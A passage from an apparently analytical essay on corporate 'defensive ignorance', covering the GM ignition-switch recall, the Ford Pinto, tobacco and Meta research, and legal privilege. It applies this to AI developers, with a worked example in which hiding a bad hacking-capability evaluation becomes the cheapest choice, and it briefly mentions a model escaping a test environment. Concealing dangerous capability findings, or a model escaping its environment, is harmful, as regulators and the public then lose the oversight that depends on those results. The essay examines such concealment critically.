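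In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators later noticed that the accident figures for Cobalts changed markedly from the 2008 model year, but couldn't explain it, because GM's records showed the same switch throughout. DeGiorgio told them he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took some of the switches apart and found the difference. GM took another 10 months to begin a recall, which grew to about 2.19 million vehicles in the United States.

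The missing part number probably delayed the diagnosis more than any other gap in the records. But it's weak evidence of defensive ignorance, because DeGiorgio may simply have wanted to hide his own mistake, and nothing in Valukas's testimony suggests that he was thinking about lawsuits.

### A list of words to avoid

On 31 January 2008, GM held a training session for engineers who worked on car interiors. The trainers went through past recalls and their causes, and finished with advice on writing. The *Consent Order* (2014), GM's settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, reproduces their slides.

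The list of words to avoid included "you're toast", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", which few engineers would have needed. It also included "always", "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "serious" and "safety". The trainers suggested replacements for some common words.

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
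| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Good or bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

Some of this is good advice. "Broke and separated 10 mm" is more informative than "failed", and the trainers also told engineers to make sure any risk they identified was dealt with. Their treatment of comments from employees who drove company cars is harder to defend. They had reviewed ten weeks of comments about safety and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language. One of their examples of an unhelpful comment was "Dangerous ... almost caused accident". The driver could have given more detail, but a safety engineer should want to hear about a near-accident.

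The trainers were clearly worried about lawsuits and publicity. They asked engineers to imagine a newspaper or television station reporting their words, and showed them a headline about Ford dismissing a call to fix a latch. They also quoted memos from two rivals, including one in which a Ford engineer had recommended a campaign to fix certain vehicles. Ford was surely embarrassed less by the engineer's wording than by the company's response, and different wording would not have helped with that.

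A DaimlerChrysler safety manager wrote the other memo in 1999. The regulator wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles slipped from park into reverse, and the manager listed the pros and cons of doing it. One "significant risk" was that the survey could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". Lawyers later used the memo against the company at trial. It is unusually direct evidence that someone at a carmaker considered the legal risk of finding out, in this case civil liability, but it doesn't establish what the company decided or why.

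Regulation gave GM a separate reason to avoid "defect" and "safety". Under federal law, a carmaker that decides in good faith that a vehicle has a safety-related defect must notify the regulator within five working days. An engineer who avoids both words will find it hard to write a statement that triggers this deadline. GM seems to have been cautious about "stall" for a similar reason. The February 2005 notice to dealers used the word, but CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported that GM later removed references to stalling. Steven Oakley, who worked on the bulletins, told Valukas's team that GM generally avoided the word because it might suggest that the company should recall the cars.

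### What Valukas found and what witnesses believed

Some GM employees told investigators that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Valukas found no evidence that anyone had ever told employees not to take notes, and compared the supposed order to an urban myth that employees passed on over the years and obeyed. So the evidence that employees avoided taking notes is fairly good, but the evidence that lawyers told them to is weak. Even so, a belief that lawyers dislike notes can have much the same effect on a company's records as a written ban, without leaving a ban for prosecutors to find.

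The phrase "GM nod" also comes from a witness, GM's chief executive Mary Barra, who used it for meetings in which everyone nodded at a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. If nobody records the nod, no one is responsible for the plan. Other witnesses described a "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader quoted both descriptions in an article for Time. They are impressions of a culture, and don't establish what happened at any particular meeting about the Cobalt. But Valukas did conclude that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he couldn't identify any actual decision-maker.

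Barra also said the investigation had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*. That finding depends on how the engineers had labelled the fault. They did weigh the cost of repairs against the benefits, but they thought the fault was an annoyance. A company is unlikely to appear to be trading safety for money if it rarely labels faults as safety problems.

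### Did the wording delay the diagnosis?

GM treated the fault as a matter of "customer satisfaction" for 11 years, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas wrote that engineers defined the stalls early on as "annoying but not particularly problematic", and that the switch then received less attention. The label also determined what the committees discussed. GM had to warn owners and repair their cars if the stalls were a safety defect, but if they were only an annoyance, it could reasonably ask whether a better switch was worth the money.

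Taking "stall" out of the bulletins probably did further damage by making them harder to find for anyone investigating stalls or the crashes that followed.

But the 2008 training slides on wording can't explain everything, because engineers had dismissed the stalls years earlier. The engineers also didn't know how their own car worked. A 2007 police report in GM's files had suggested a link between the ignition position and an airbag that didn't inflate, but the lawyers and engineers working on such cases learned of it only in 2014, according to CNNMoney. GM could have missed the connection even if everybody had written bluntly.

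The regulator reviewed data on Cobalt airbags in 2007 and 2010 and decided both times that it had too little for a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. GM hadn't told the regulator about the ignition switch.

Tim Murphy, who chaired a House subcommittee investigating the recall, said that Valukas had found no apparent cover-up or conspiracy (Murphy, 2014, *Opening Statement of the Honorable Tim Murphy*). But the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It accused him of omitting material showing that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect. If the group is right, at least some people at GM knew that "customer satisfaction" was the wrong label, and the case looks much more like deliberate avoidance.

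Outsiders can't fully check which account is right. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Valukas chaired Jenner & Block, a law firm that had represented GM. According to Courthouse News, GM gave plaintiffs the report and the documents it cited, but a federal judge ruled that the company didn't have to hand over the firm's interview notes.

### Where the fear came from

GM's trainers could draw on many examples besides the two memos, the most famous being the Ford Pinto. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. A jury awarded Grimshaw compensation plus $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the result in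 *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that Ford calculated in a secret memo that letting Pinto owners burn to death would cost less than spending $11 a car on a fix. Ford's staff wrote the memo for the regulator, about a proposed rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. It covered cars across the American industry, not the Pinto in particular, and its value of about $200,000 per life came from the regulator. The Grimshaw jury never saw the memo because the judge had kept it out of evidence.

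Schwartz's correction changes the lesson, but it doesn't clear Ford. The jurors saw crash tests in which the fuel system failed at low speeds, and evidence that Ford had postponed cheap improvements to save money. Ford lost because it had found a danger and left it in place, so a rule against putting a price on life in writing wouldn't have helped. More disturbingly, a rule against crash tests might have helped Ford in court.

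GM had its own memo, in which a low-level engineer named Edward Ivey estimated in 1973 what fuel fires after collisions cost the company. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, report that he assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each and arrived at $2.40 per car. He added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life". A GM lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that Ivey's documents were among the "most harmful and most damaging" that GM might ever have to produce.

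At first GM could argue that Ivey's calculations were his own and had nothing to do with company policy. That defence failed in a 1998 Florida case, when the plaintiffs also obtained the lawyer's comment. The jury awarded $33 million to the family of a 13-year-old boy who had died in a burning Oldsmobile. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, although the judge later reduced the total.

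The two documents don't explain the whole Los Angeles award. A drunk driver had hit the Malibu at 70 miles per hour, and GM's lawyers complained that they weren't allowed to tell the jury he was drunk. Still, the 1981 comment seems to have hurt GM more than the engineer's estimate it discussed. A lawyer had worried in writing about one engineer's estimate, which made it look like a company secret.

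### Do juries punish companies for analysing risk?

The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave nearly 500 people who were eligible for jury service written accounts of a case in which a car's design had led to deaths by fire. In some versions, the carmaker had rejected a safer design after comparing its cost with the value of the lives it would save. In another, it had made no such comparison. Participants said whether they would award punitive damages, and how much.

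The analysis didn't protect the company and tended to increase the awards. A carmaker that put a higher value on each life faced larger awards than one that used a lower value, even though the higher value would justify spending more on safety. Viscusi thought participants used the carmaker's value as a starting point and went above it to get the company's attention.

This supports the carmakers' fear, with some qualifications. Participants read a short account and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear lawyers argue for weeks and then have to persuade one another. The carmaker also left the danger in place in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether jurors punish companies that study a risk and then fix it. Viscusi also didn't measure how companies respond. They might stop analysing risks, or keep analysing them without writing the numbers down.

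All of these awards were civil. In the worked example of the untested AI model, they would have a similar effect to the loss of business after a leaked report.

### Did avoiding the words protect anyone?

For about a decade, GM's habits probably protected it from the regulator and from some plaintiffs. It fought or settled lawsuits one at a time. Claire McCaskill, who chaired a Senate hearing on the recall, called this "whack-a-mole to minimize liability in individual lawsuits", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). But in 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned the company that it might face punitive damages for leaving the problem alone for so many years.

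In the consent order of May 2014, GM admitted that it had failed to notify the regulator in time and agreed to pay $35 million, the most the law allowed for a related series of violations. That is about $16 for each recalled vehicle. The order also required GM to train its staff to document problems properly and to discuss defects and their safety consequences. The training had to "expressly disavow" the kind of advice in the 2008 slides. Most of GM's obligations lasted three years, but the training requirement had no end date. In remarks published by NHTSA (2014), the agency's acting head, David Friedman, complained that GM's earlier training materials had explicitly discouraged words such as "defect" and "dangerous". GM had also warned engineers to think about how their words would look in public.

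The order left GM open to prosecution. In September 2015 federal prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from the regulator and with wire fraud for misleading customers about safety. GM signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. It forfeited $900 million, roughly $410 per recalled vehicle and more than 25 times the regulator's penalty. The case mainly concerned the period from spring 2012, by which time some GM staff understood that the switch could disable the airbags. Prosecutors could argue that GM knew about the defect even without a report that used the word "defect".

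GM also paid victims through a fund with no overall limit. Its administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, told McCaskill's hearing that people who had already settled with GM could claim again, so the earlier settlements didn't end the company's costs. He had accepted claims for 104 deaths by early summer 2015, according to Steinzor's *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (2015). The final figures were 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017).

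The employees fared better than the company because prosecutors charged no individuals. Fifteen employees did lose their jobs, including DeGiorgio and, according to Business Standard, three lawyers. Scattered knowledge may have protected some of them, since Valukas found that Barra and other top officials had known few details about the switch.

Ford's experience suggests why carmakers hadn't worried much about criminal law. In 1978 a van hit a Pinto in Indiana, and three teenage girls died in the fire. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide. The state had only recently extended that crime to companies, so the trial was largely about whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair their cars in the weeks before the crash. The judge kept most of Ford's internal documents from the jury, partly because they concerned earlier models, and the jury acquitted Ford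 in March 1980. The maximum fine was $30,000, and a civil jury had already tried to make Ford pay more than 4,000 times as much.

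## Can lawyers keep risk research secret?

Lawyers can usually keep their own advice about a danger secret. They have a much harder time protecting a technical report that the company needed anyway, and putting a fact in a legal memo doesn't make it secret. But a lawyer who doubts that a court will protect a report can ask the experts not to write one.

At GM, some employees took no notes because they believed that lawyers didn't want any. In computer security, a company that suspects a break-in often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer openly directs the technical investigation. This is the closest tested parallel to a lawyer-run evaluation of an AI model. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the practice from 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators (specialists who work out how hackers got in), insurers and regulators. The lawyers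 mainly feared civil suits and, to a lesser extent, regulators, and they hardly worried that the hacked company would be prosecuted.

### How a lawyer takes charge

The process often starts with insurance, because the emergency number on many policies goes straight to a law firm. The law firm hires the investigators under a three-way contract with the company, which defines their job as helping the lawyer give legal advice. Many lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the company, and some pay them from the company's legal budget.

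Lawyers then control who talks to whom. Most let investigators ask the company's technical staff for computer logs, but insist on joining any conversation about what went wrong. They share the main findings with only a few decision-makers. The employees who know the systems best may join a call to answer questions and then have to leave.

Any written report goes first to the lawyer, who often edits it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". The lawyer may then summarise the report in a separate memo, which a court is more likely to protect from disclosure, or have the investigators give their findings orally.

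### What the law protects

The leading case on attorney-client privilege for company staff is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, was paying foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed them and other staff. The company reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the tax authorities then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

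An appeals court had held that attorney-client privilege covered only the senior people at Upjohn who would act on the lawyer's advice. It feared that a broader rule would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior employees often have the information the lawyer needs. It protected what employees, at management's request, had told the lawyers about their work so that the company could get legal advice.

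The privilege doesn't protect the facts themselves. The tax authorities could question the same employees about the payments, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Likewise, an AI developer could refuse to reveal what an engineer told its lawyer, but a plaintiff could still ask the engineer under oath whether the model can hack.

The privilege can also cover outside experts. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended it to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Lawyers who hire forensic investigators rely on this rule.

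Many documents serve both legal and business purposes, and federal appeals courts disagree about how important the legal purpose must be to keep them secret. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit considered an internal fraud investigation at Kellogg Brown & Root, a military contractor. The trial judge had ordered the company to hand over its files because regulations and company policy required the investigation. The appeals court reversed the order, saying it was enough that getting legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes.

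The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *In re Grand Jury* (2021), a dispute over tax documents in a criminal investigation. It held that a document is privileged only if its primary purpose was legal advice, but left open whether a looser test might apply in close cases. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in January 2023 without resolving the disagreement.

Work product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can get the factual parts by showing that it substantially needs them and has no other reasonable way to obtain the equivalent. A lawyer's opinions have much stronger protection. The Supreme Court justified the rule in 1947 by warning that without it, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten".

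A company can lose, or "waive", these protections by sharing a document. Showing a privileged document to any outsider can waive the privilege, and some courts have suggested that circulating it to employees who don't need it for legal purposes could too. Work product protection usually survives unless the document reaches an adversary. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to a regulator must also give it to people who sue it. Congress has made narrow exceptions, including a 2022 law that lets operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents to the federal government without waiving privilege.

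Under the crime-fraud exception, a client can't keep legal advice secret if the client sought it to commit or hide a crime or fraud. Advice about a past crime normally stays privileged. Judges have applied the exception in litigation against tobacco companies and Meta. *United States v. Zolin* (1989) allows federal judges to read disputed documents in private if there is a reasonable basis to suspect the exception applies.

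The crime-fraud exception might help prosecutors in the earlier scenario of a developer that narrows a hacking test on legal advice, but they would have to show that the developer wanted the advice in order to release the model illegally. Asking for an oral briefing instead of a report isn't normally a crime or a fraud, so the exception doesn't apply to most of the practices described here.

### Capital One, Clark Hill and Rutter's

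In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The day after discovering the theft, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate at Debevoise's direction. Mandiant's report went to the law firm first, and then to the bank's board, its legal department and dozens of technical employees.

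When customers sued, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for almost identical services, and the court found that the bank hadn't shown Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit.

The law firm Clark Hill lost client data in a 2017 cyberattack. Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege* explains that Clark Hill tried to rely on a "two-track" approach, in which one investigation serves the business and another serves the lawyers. The firm already had a security contractor, eSentire, and claimed privilege for a report by a second company, Duff & Phelps. In January 2021 a federal court in Washington, D.C. rejected the claim. According to Alston & Bird (2021), the court found that Clark Hill really wanted security expertise, not legal advice. Baker Donelson's *Privilege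 Under Fire* points out that Clark Hill had shared the report widely and used it in its operations.

Later that year a Pennsylvania court ordered the convenience-store chain Rutter's to produce its investigators' report. Their contract suggested that nobody yet knew whether a breach had happened, so the company could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit. The investigators had also worked alongside the company's technical staff and given their findings directly to the company.

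Some claims of privilege succeed. In 2017 a California court protected a report on a data breach at Experian, a credit-reporting company. The report had gone to outside lawyers, and Experian's own response team had received only a redacted version. The Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity* says that several decisions still support protection, depending on the facts of each case. But according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, some courts now question privilege even for messages between a company and its lawyer if a forensic firm is copied in.

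### The reports that nobody wrote

After the Capital One ruling, many lawyers became stricter about written reports. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 23 breach lawyers. All of them said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that more than 75% now produced none. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document all the mistakes.

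Lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One feared that investigators would suggest nine improvements, the client would make only three, and a later attack would exploit one of the other six. A plaintiff could then argue that the client had ignored its own expert. Several lawyers were least likely to want a report when the client's security had been very poor and the client therefore had the most to learn.

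Interviews can't show how common these practices are, as the researchers acknowledge. But the lawyers described conduct that reflects badly on them, and the investigators independently said that written reports had become rarer.

The legal benefit of secrecy may be small. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits that are filed reach discovery. The researchers suspect that some law firms overstate its value because secrecy keeps them in charge of the work.

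### An AI evaluation run by lawyers

Suppose an AI developer's outside lawyers hire a firm to test whether a new model can hack. The firm sends its report to the lawyers, who tell the executives what the firm found. The executives use the findings to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add.

The developer would have trouble claiming privilege for the report, because it needed the test to make a business decision. If it tests all its major models, it would have run this test without the lawyers. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross made a similar claim after a data breach, to withhold security audits from before the breach, and the claim failed. The judge called the audits "normal business functions performed on a regular basis", and held that putting lawyers in charge of them made no difference.

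Work product protection is also doubtful for research done before release, because a company usually can't say it expects a lawsuit over a harm that hasn't happened. A developer might argue that the recent break-ins by AI agents make lawsuits foreseeable, but it would still have to explain why it wouldn't have run much the same test anyway for its own purposes.

If a statute required the hacking test, the developer could argue that its lawyers needed the results to judge whether the company was complying. Schwarcz and colleagues think that technical work doesn't become privileged merely because the law demands it. The Kellogg Brown & Root decision gives the developer a better argument, since it protected an investigation that regulations required. But the purpose of that investigation was to find out whether employees had broken the law, while a hacking test is mostly about engineering. The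 decision also came from the D.C. Circuit, so it doesn't bind the federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Those courts follow the Ninth Circuit, although California's state courts are more willing to protect communications with mixed purposes.

A memo from the developer's lawyer on whether the release would be legal should be privileged. The work of a consultant whose only job was to help the lawyer assess compliance might be too, as a court held in a case about the restaurant chain Arby's. But a plaintiff could still question the engineers, ask for the raw logs, or perhaps have an expert test the model.

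Although privilege is weak before an incident, companies apparently haven't stopped testing their cybersecurity. Most people in the study thought that the benefits of security tests easily outweighed the risk of creating evidence. This is some of the better evidence against a strong version of the defensive ignorance theory. Lawyers did tone reports down, though, and one who received an alarming assessment told the testers to leave it as a draft.

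This evidence may not fully apply to AI, because a company that skips a security test may be hacked itself, whereas a developer that skips testing a model's hacking abilities mainly endangers other people. The study also didn't include interviews with companies' in-house chief lawyers, who might know about tests that were never run.

Even a weak claim of privilege can make hiding a bad test result a developer's cheapest choice. In the worked example, suppose courts treat ignorance as knowledge often enough that not testing costs $16 million, while honest testing costs $10 million. If prosecutors have a 40% chance of proving what the developer knew, hiding a bad result costs $13 million. If a privilege claim halves that chance, hiding it costs $9 million. As before, this applies mainly to a developer that can also show the court something reassuring.

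### What secrecy is good for

The best argument for privilege is that people are more candid when they expect it. In Upjohn, the government argued that fear of liability was enough to make companies consult lawyers. The Supreme Court replied that the "depth and quality" of their investigations would suffer without privilege. It also reasoned that privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the conversation with the lawyer had never happened. That reasoning makes sense for an interview that would not have taken place without privilege, but much less for a test the company would have run anyway.

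Lawyers can also reduce harm directly, by telling a company that it must notify victims or that a planned release would be illegal. One outside lawyer took investigators' recommendations to a company's board. Presenting a security problem to a board as a legal risk can help to get money for a fix. Early theories about an incident are often wrong, so there is some reason not to circulate them.

The argument that lawyers speed up an investigation is weaker. A specialist law firm can bring in experienced investigators at any hour and keep track of reporting deadlines. But investigators complained that privilege "slows communications at every level", and that evidence could disappear while they waited for a lawyer to relay a question.

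Schwarcz and colleagues propose a legal privilege that would protect a company's response to a security breach, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but would require the company to disclose specified technical findings. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), the company couldn't waive the privilege, which wouldn't cover security measures taken before the incident. A similar rule for AI would leave tests done before release open to plaintiffs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* asks governments to change discovery rules so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy incident data.

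### Who doesn't learn

When a company avoids written reports, its engineers are the first affected. They can't check a year later whether they have fixed everything, and they have less to show managers when they ask for money. Some findings are also too detailed to pass on by word of mouth. One investigator pointed out that nobody will read aloud a list of 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block. Others said that lawyers garbled technical advice when they relayed it. An AI developer that handled its evaluations this way might tell its safeguards team that the model can hack, but not which attacks worked.

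Insurers almost never receive investigators' written findings, although the findings could help them work out which precautions prevent attacks. One underwriter said that after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, the company rebuilt its risk model from the underwriter's own understanding, "not from real data". A regulator said investigators have mostly stopped writing the reports it might ask for.

Secrecy also deprives other companies of information they could use to protect themselves. One lawyer, who usually does ask for written reports, said opposing lawyers had refused to give him the technical traces that hackers had left, which other companies could use to check their own systems. If an AI developer's lawyers withheld a method its model had used to escape a test environment, a rival with a similar model might learn of it only when its own model escaped.

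## What happened when lawyers controlled research at tobacco companies and Meta?

Lawyers for the American cigarette makers helped choose the industry's research and kept much of it secret for decades. Former researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, say that lawyers blocked or narrowed studies of harm to children. Meta denies this. In both cases the lawyers mainly feared civil suits and regulators, and written records of their involvement later helped the companies' opponents.

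### Special projects

In 1954 the cigarette makers set up a joint research body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. They told the public that it funded independent and objective science, but it also paid for "special projects" that the industry's lawyers had picked. The Justice Department (2003), in proposed findings for its case against the industry, described lawyers recommending projects, six companies approving them, and lawyers administering the work.

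That was one side's argument, but *JAMA*, a medical journal, had already published similar evidence. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on internal papers from Brown & Williamson, then the third-biggest American cigarette maker, and its British parent company, BAT. It found that scientific merit had little influence on which projects were chosen, and that the industry had used the results to influence public policy.

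The tobacco companies' lawyers paid for a good deal of research, but they wanted studies that would help in court. If a study turned out badly, they could argue that it was part of their preparation for a trial and therefore secret. In *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc.*, a New York case brought by a smoker with cancer, the cigarette maker Liggett claimed privilege over 123 documents about special projects, and the magistrate judge had to read them all in private (Boyle 1996).

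Over 30 years, lawyers at R.J. Reynolds, the second-largest firm, also limited what the company's own scientists could study and publish, according to a 1985 memo. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says* reports that they suppressed a scientist's discovery of how to remove carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke. The lawyers may have worried that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that the others were dangerous.

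At a 1998 trial in Minnesota, the state's lawyer asked a tobacco company scientist about a memo on research reports with "objectionable" sections. The memo suggested asking the researchers to rewrite those sections as an alternative to "invalidation". The witness saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising on drafts, especially if they found a report ambiguous. A defence lawyer complained that the state was taking documents out of context, according to the Minnesota Daily.

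### Removing the "deadwood"

By 1985 more smokers' families were suing and demanding internal documents. J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, marked certain scientific reports with an X and told the company's head of research that they were "deadwood", according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). In a memo quoted in *Act III, Scene 2*, on the website of the television documentary series Frontline, Wells suggested that staff pull the reports, box them up and store them in the basement, and said the company would consider shipping them to BAT later. Nobody in the department was to make any "notes, memos or lists".

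The memo doesn't show that anyone destroyed a report, and companies clear out old files for ordinary reasons. But a routine clear-out doesn't require a lawyer to choose scientific reports by subject, or a ban on listing what was removed. BAT was also a foreign company, so American plaintiffs might have found it harder to get documents from its files.

Wells also worried about new research, warning in a 1986 memo about BAT's science that a plaintiff could use such data. According to Frontline, lawyers decided who could know about which studies, and some avoided knowledge themselves by asking scientists not to tell them about research considered too sensitive. The memo in which Wells advised against keeping records survived.

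### How the files came out

The first serious challenge to the lawyers' secrecy came in a suit over the death of Peter Rossi, who had smoked for 40 years. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc., et al*, the plaintiff wanted documents from the industry's research institute. About 1,500 of them concerned special projects, and the companies claimed privilege. A magistrate judge and a special master (a lawyer the court appoints to resolve disputes) sided with the companies.

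In February 1992 a federal judge, Lee Sarokin, rejected the companies' privilege claims under the crime-fraud exception, because there was evidence that they had used their lawyers to deceive the public about the council's independence. Frontline's *Plantiff v. Liggett Group* reproduces parts of his opinion. But in September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out his order because he had relied on evidence from another smoker's trial and hadn't given the companies a proper chance to answer the accusation. The court also took him off the case because his harsh language about the industry made him appear biased.

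The plaintiff therefore lost that round, but the appeals court had set out a procedure that others could use. A Florida trial judge followed it in the state's own suit and found enough initial evidence of crime or fraud. The companies appealed, and Warner, writing for the Florida appeals court in 1997, said the state's courts had never decided the standard of proof. In Minnesota, a special master, Gehan, heard three days of argument about privilege in July 1997 (*Report of Special Master*). The trial court found initial evidence of crime or fraud and reviewed the documents by category. In 1998 a congressional committee published 39,000 of the industry's documents, including the R.J. Reynolds memo.

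By then a leak had done much of the damage. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, had taken copies of the company's papers. They reached Congress and then the internet, through a professor who had received a set from an anonymous sender calling himself "Mr. Butts", according to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*.

In 1999 the Justice Department sued the tobacco industry under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law designed for organised crime that also allows civil suits. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006. She wrote that lawyers had played "an absolutely central role" at every stage of the fraud. They had told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, and had vetted papers to protect the industry, according to Discover's *Seven Days to Go*. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently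 barred the companies from running the Council for Tobacco Research or any successor. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

### Did the secrecy work for the cigarette makers?

Lawyers' control of tobacco research didn't hide the main danger of smoking, because independent scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, confirmed the link in 1964.

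Lawyers' control of tobacco research probably delayed public knowledge that nicotine is addictive. Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer, wrote in an internal memo in July 1963 that it was. The Surgeon General didn't reach that conclusion until 1988. Other scientists might have taken years to accept the company's evidence, but they never had the chance to examine it. Consumers also lost any benefit from the carbon monoxide discovery.

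For a long time the tobacco companies did well in court. No jury awarded damages for a smoker's lung cancer until the late 1980s, when one awarded them to the family of Rose Cipollone, and a higher court overturned that award. Secrecy helped the companies, but many jurors also blamed smokers for choosing to smoke. After the leaks and the crime-fraud rulings, the companies' legal position collapsed, and in 1998 the largest of them agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

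The federal case cost them much less. The government first sought $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law didn't allow it to recover money for past wrongdoing. The government cut its demand to $130 billion and later to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler awarded none of it. Secrecy seems to have given the companies decades of profit before they had to pay, so a manager who expected to retire within ten years might reasonably have judged that it worked.

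### Meta after the 2021 leak

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a departing Facebook employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company, which renamed itself Meta the next month, replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that for most other problems, more of the teenagers who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Its head of global affairs denied in an interview that the company brushed research it had commissioned "under the carpet" if it disliked the results.

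Four years later, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing *Hidden Harms* (2025). They were among six whistleblowers who accused Meta of suppressing research, much of it on virtual reality (VR). In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said Meta didn't assign anyone to study whether its VR software was safe for children until 2022, eight years after it bought the headset maker Oculus. She took the job, and Meta gave her a "legal counterpart" who decided what she could study and checked that her reports wouldn't create "risk" if they became public. She said Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, so she couldn't tell senators what percentage of children had suffered these harms.

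Sattizahn also said that a teenage boy in Germany had told an interviewer that strangers sexually propositioned him and a younger relative in VR. According to PBS (2025), Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered staff to delete the recording and that the final report left out the boy's account. A letter published by Senator Blackburn's office alleges that, under a "Social Issues Protocol", research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying had to go through extra review, and monitors from the legal department altered or blocked studies.

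The most direct allegation of defensive ignorance concerns children's ages. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company that knows it is collecting data from a child under 13 needs a parent's consent. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged underage users, it would have had to remove them and report lower user numbers to shareholders. In 2023 Meta said it had no record of large numbers of underage children using its headsets. Savage said Meta had purposely avoided collecting that data and had refused research proposals that would have addressed the gap. She said everyone at the company knew that the platform was full of children.

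If Savage is right, Meta's conduct looks a lot like willful blindness. COPPA is a civil law, though, and nobody has tested her account at a criminal trial.

Meta rejects these accusations. Its spokesperson Dani Lever called the whistleblowers' examples cherry-picked, according to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*, which appears to reproduce a news report. Meta also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its VR division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and well-being. That makes an outright ban on such research hard to believe, but the figure doesn't show how many proposals Meta refused, or whether lawyers had removed the most important questions from the approved studies.

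### Four documents in Washington, D.C.

The best evidence on these questions comes from a consumer protection suit that the District of Columbia brought against Meta in 2023. The District's lawyers found four documents among those Meta had handed over that seemed to contain legal advice, and they told Meta. Meta took the documents back and claimed privilege.

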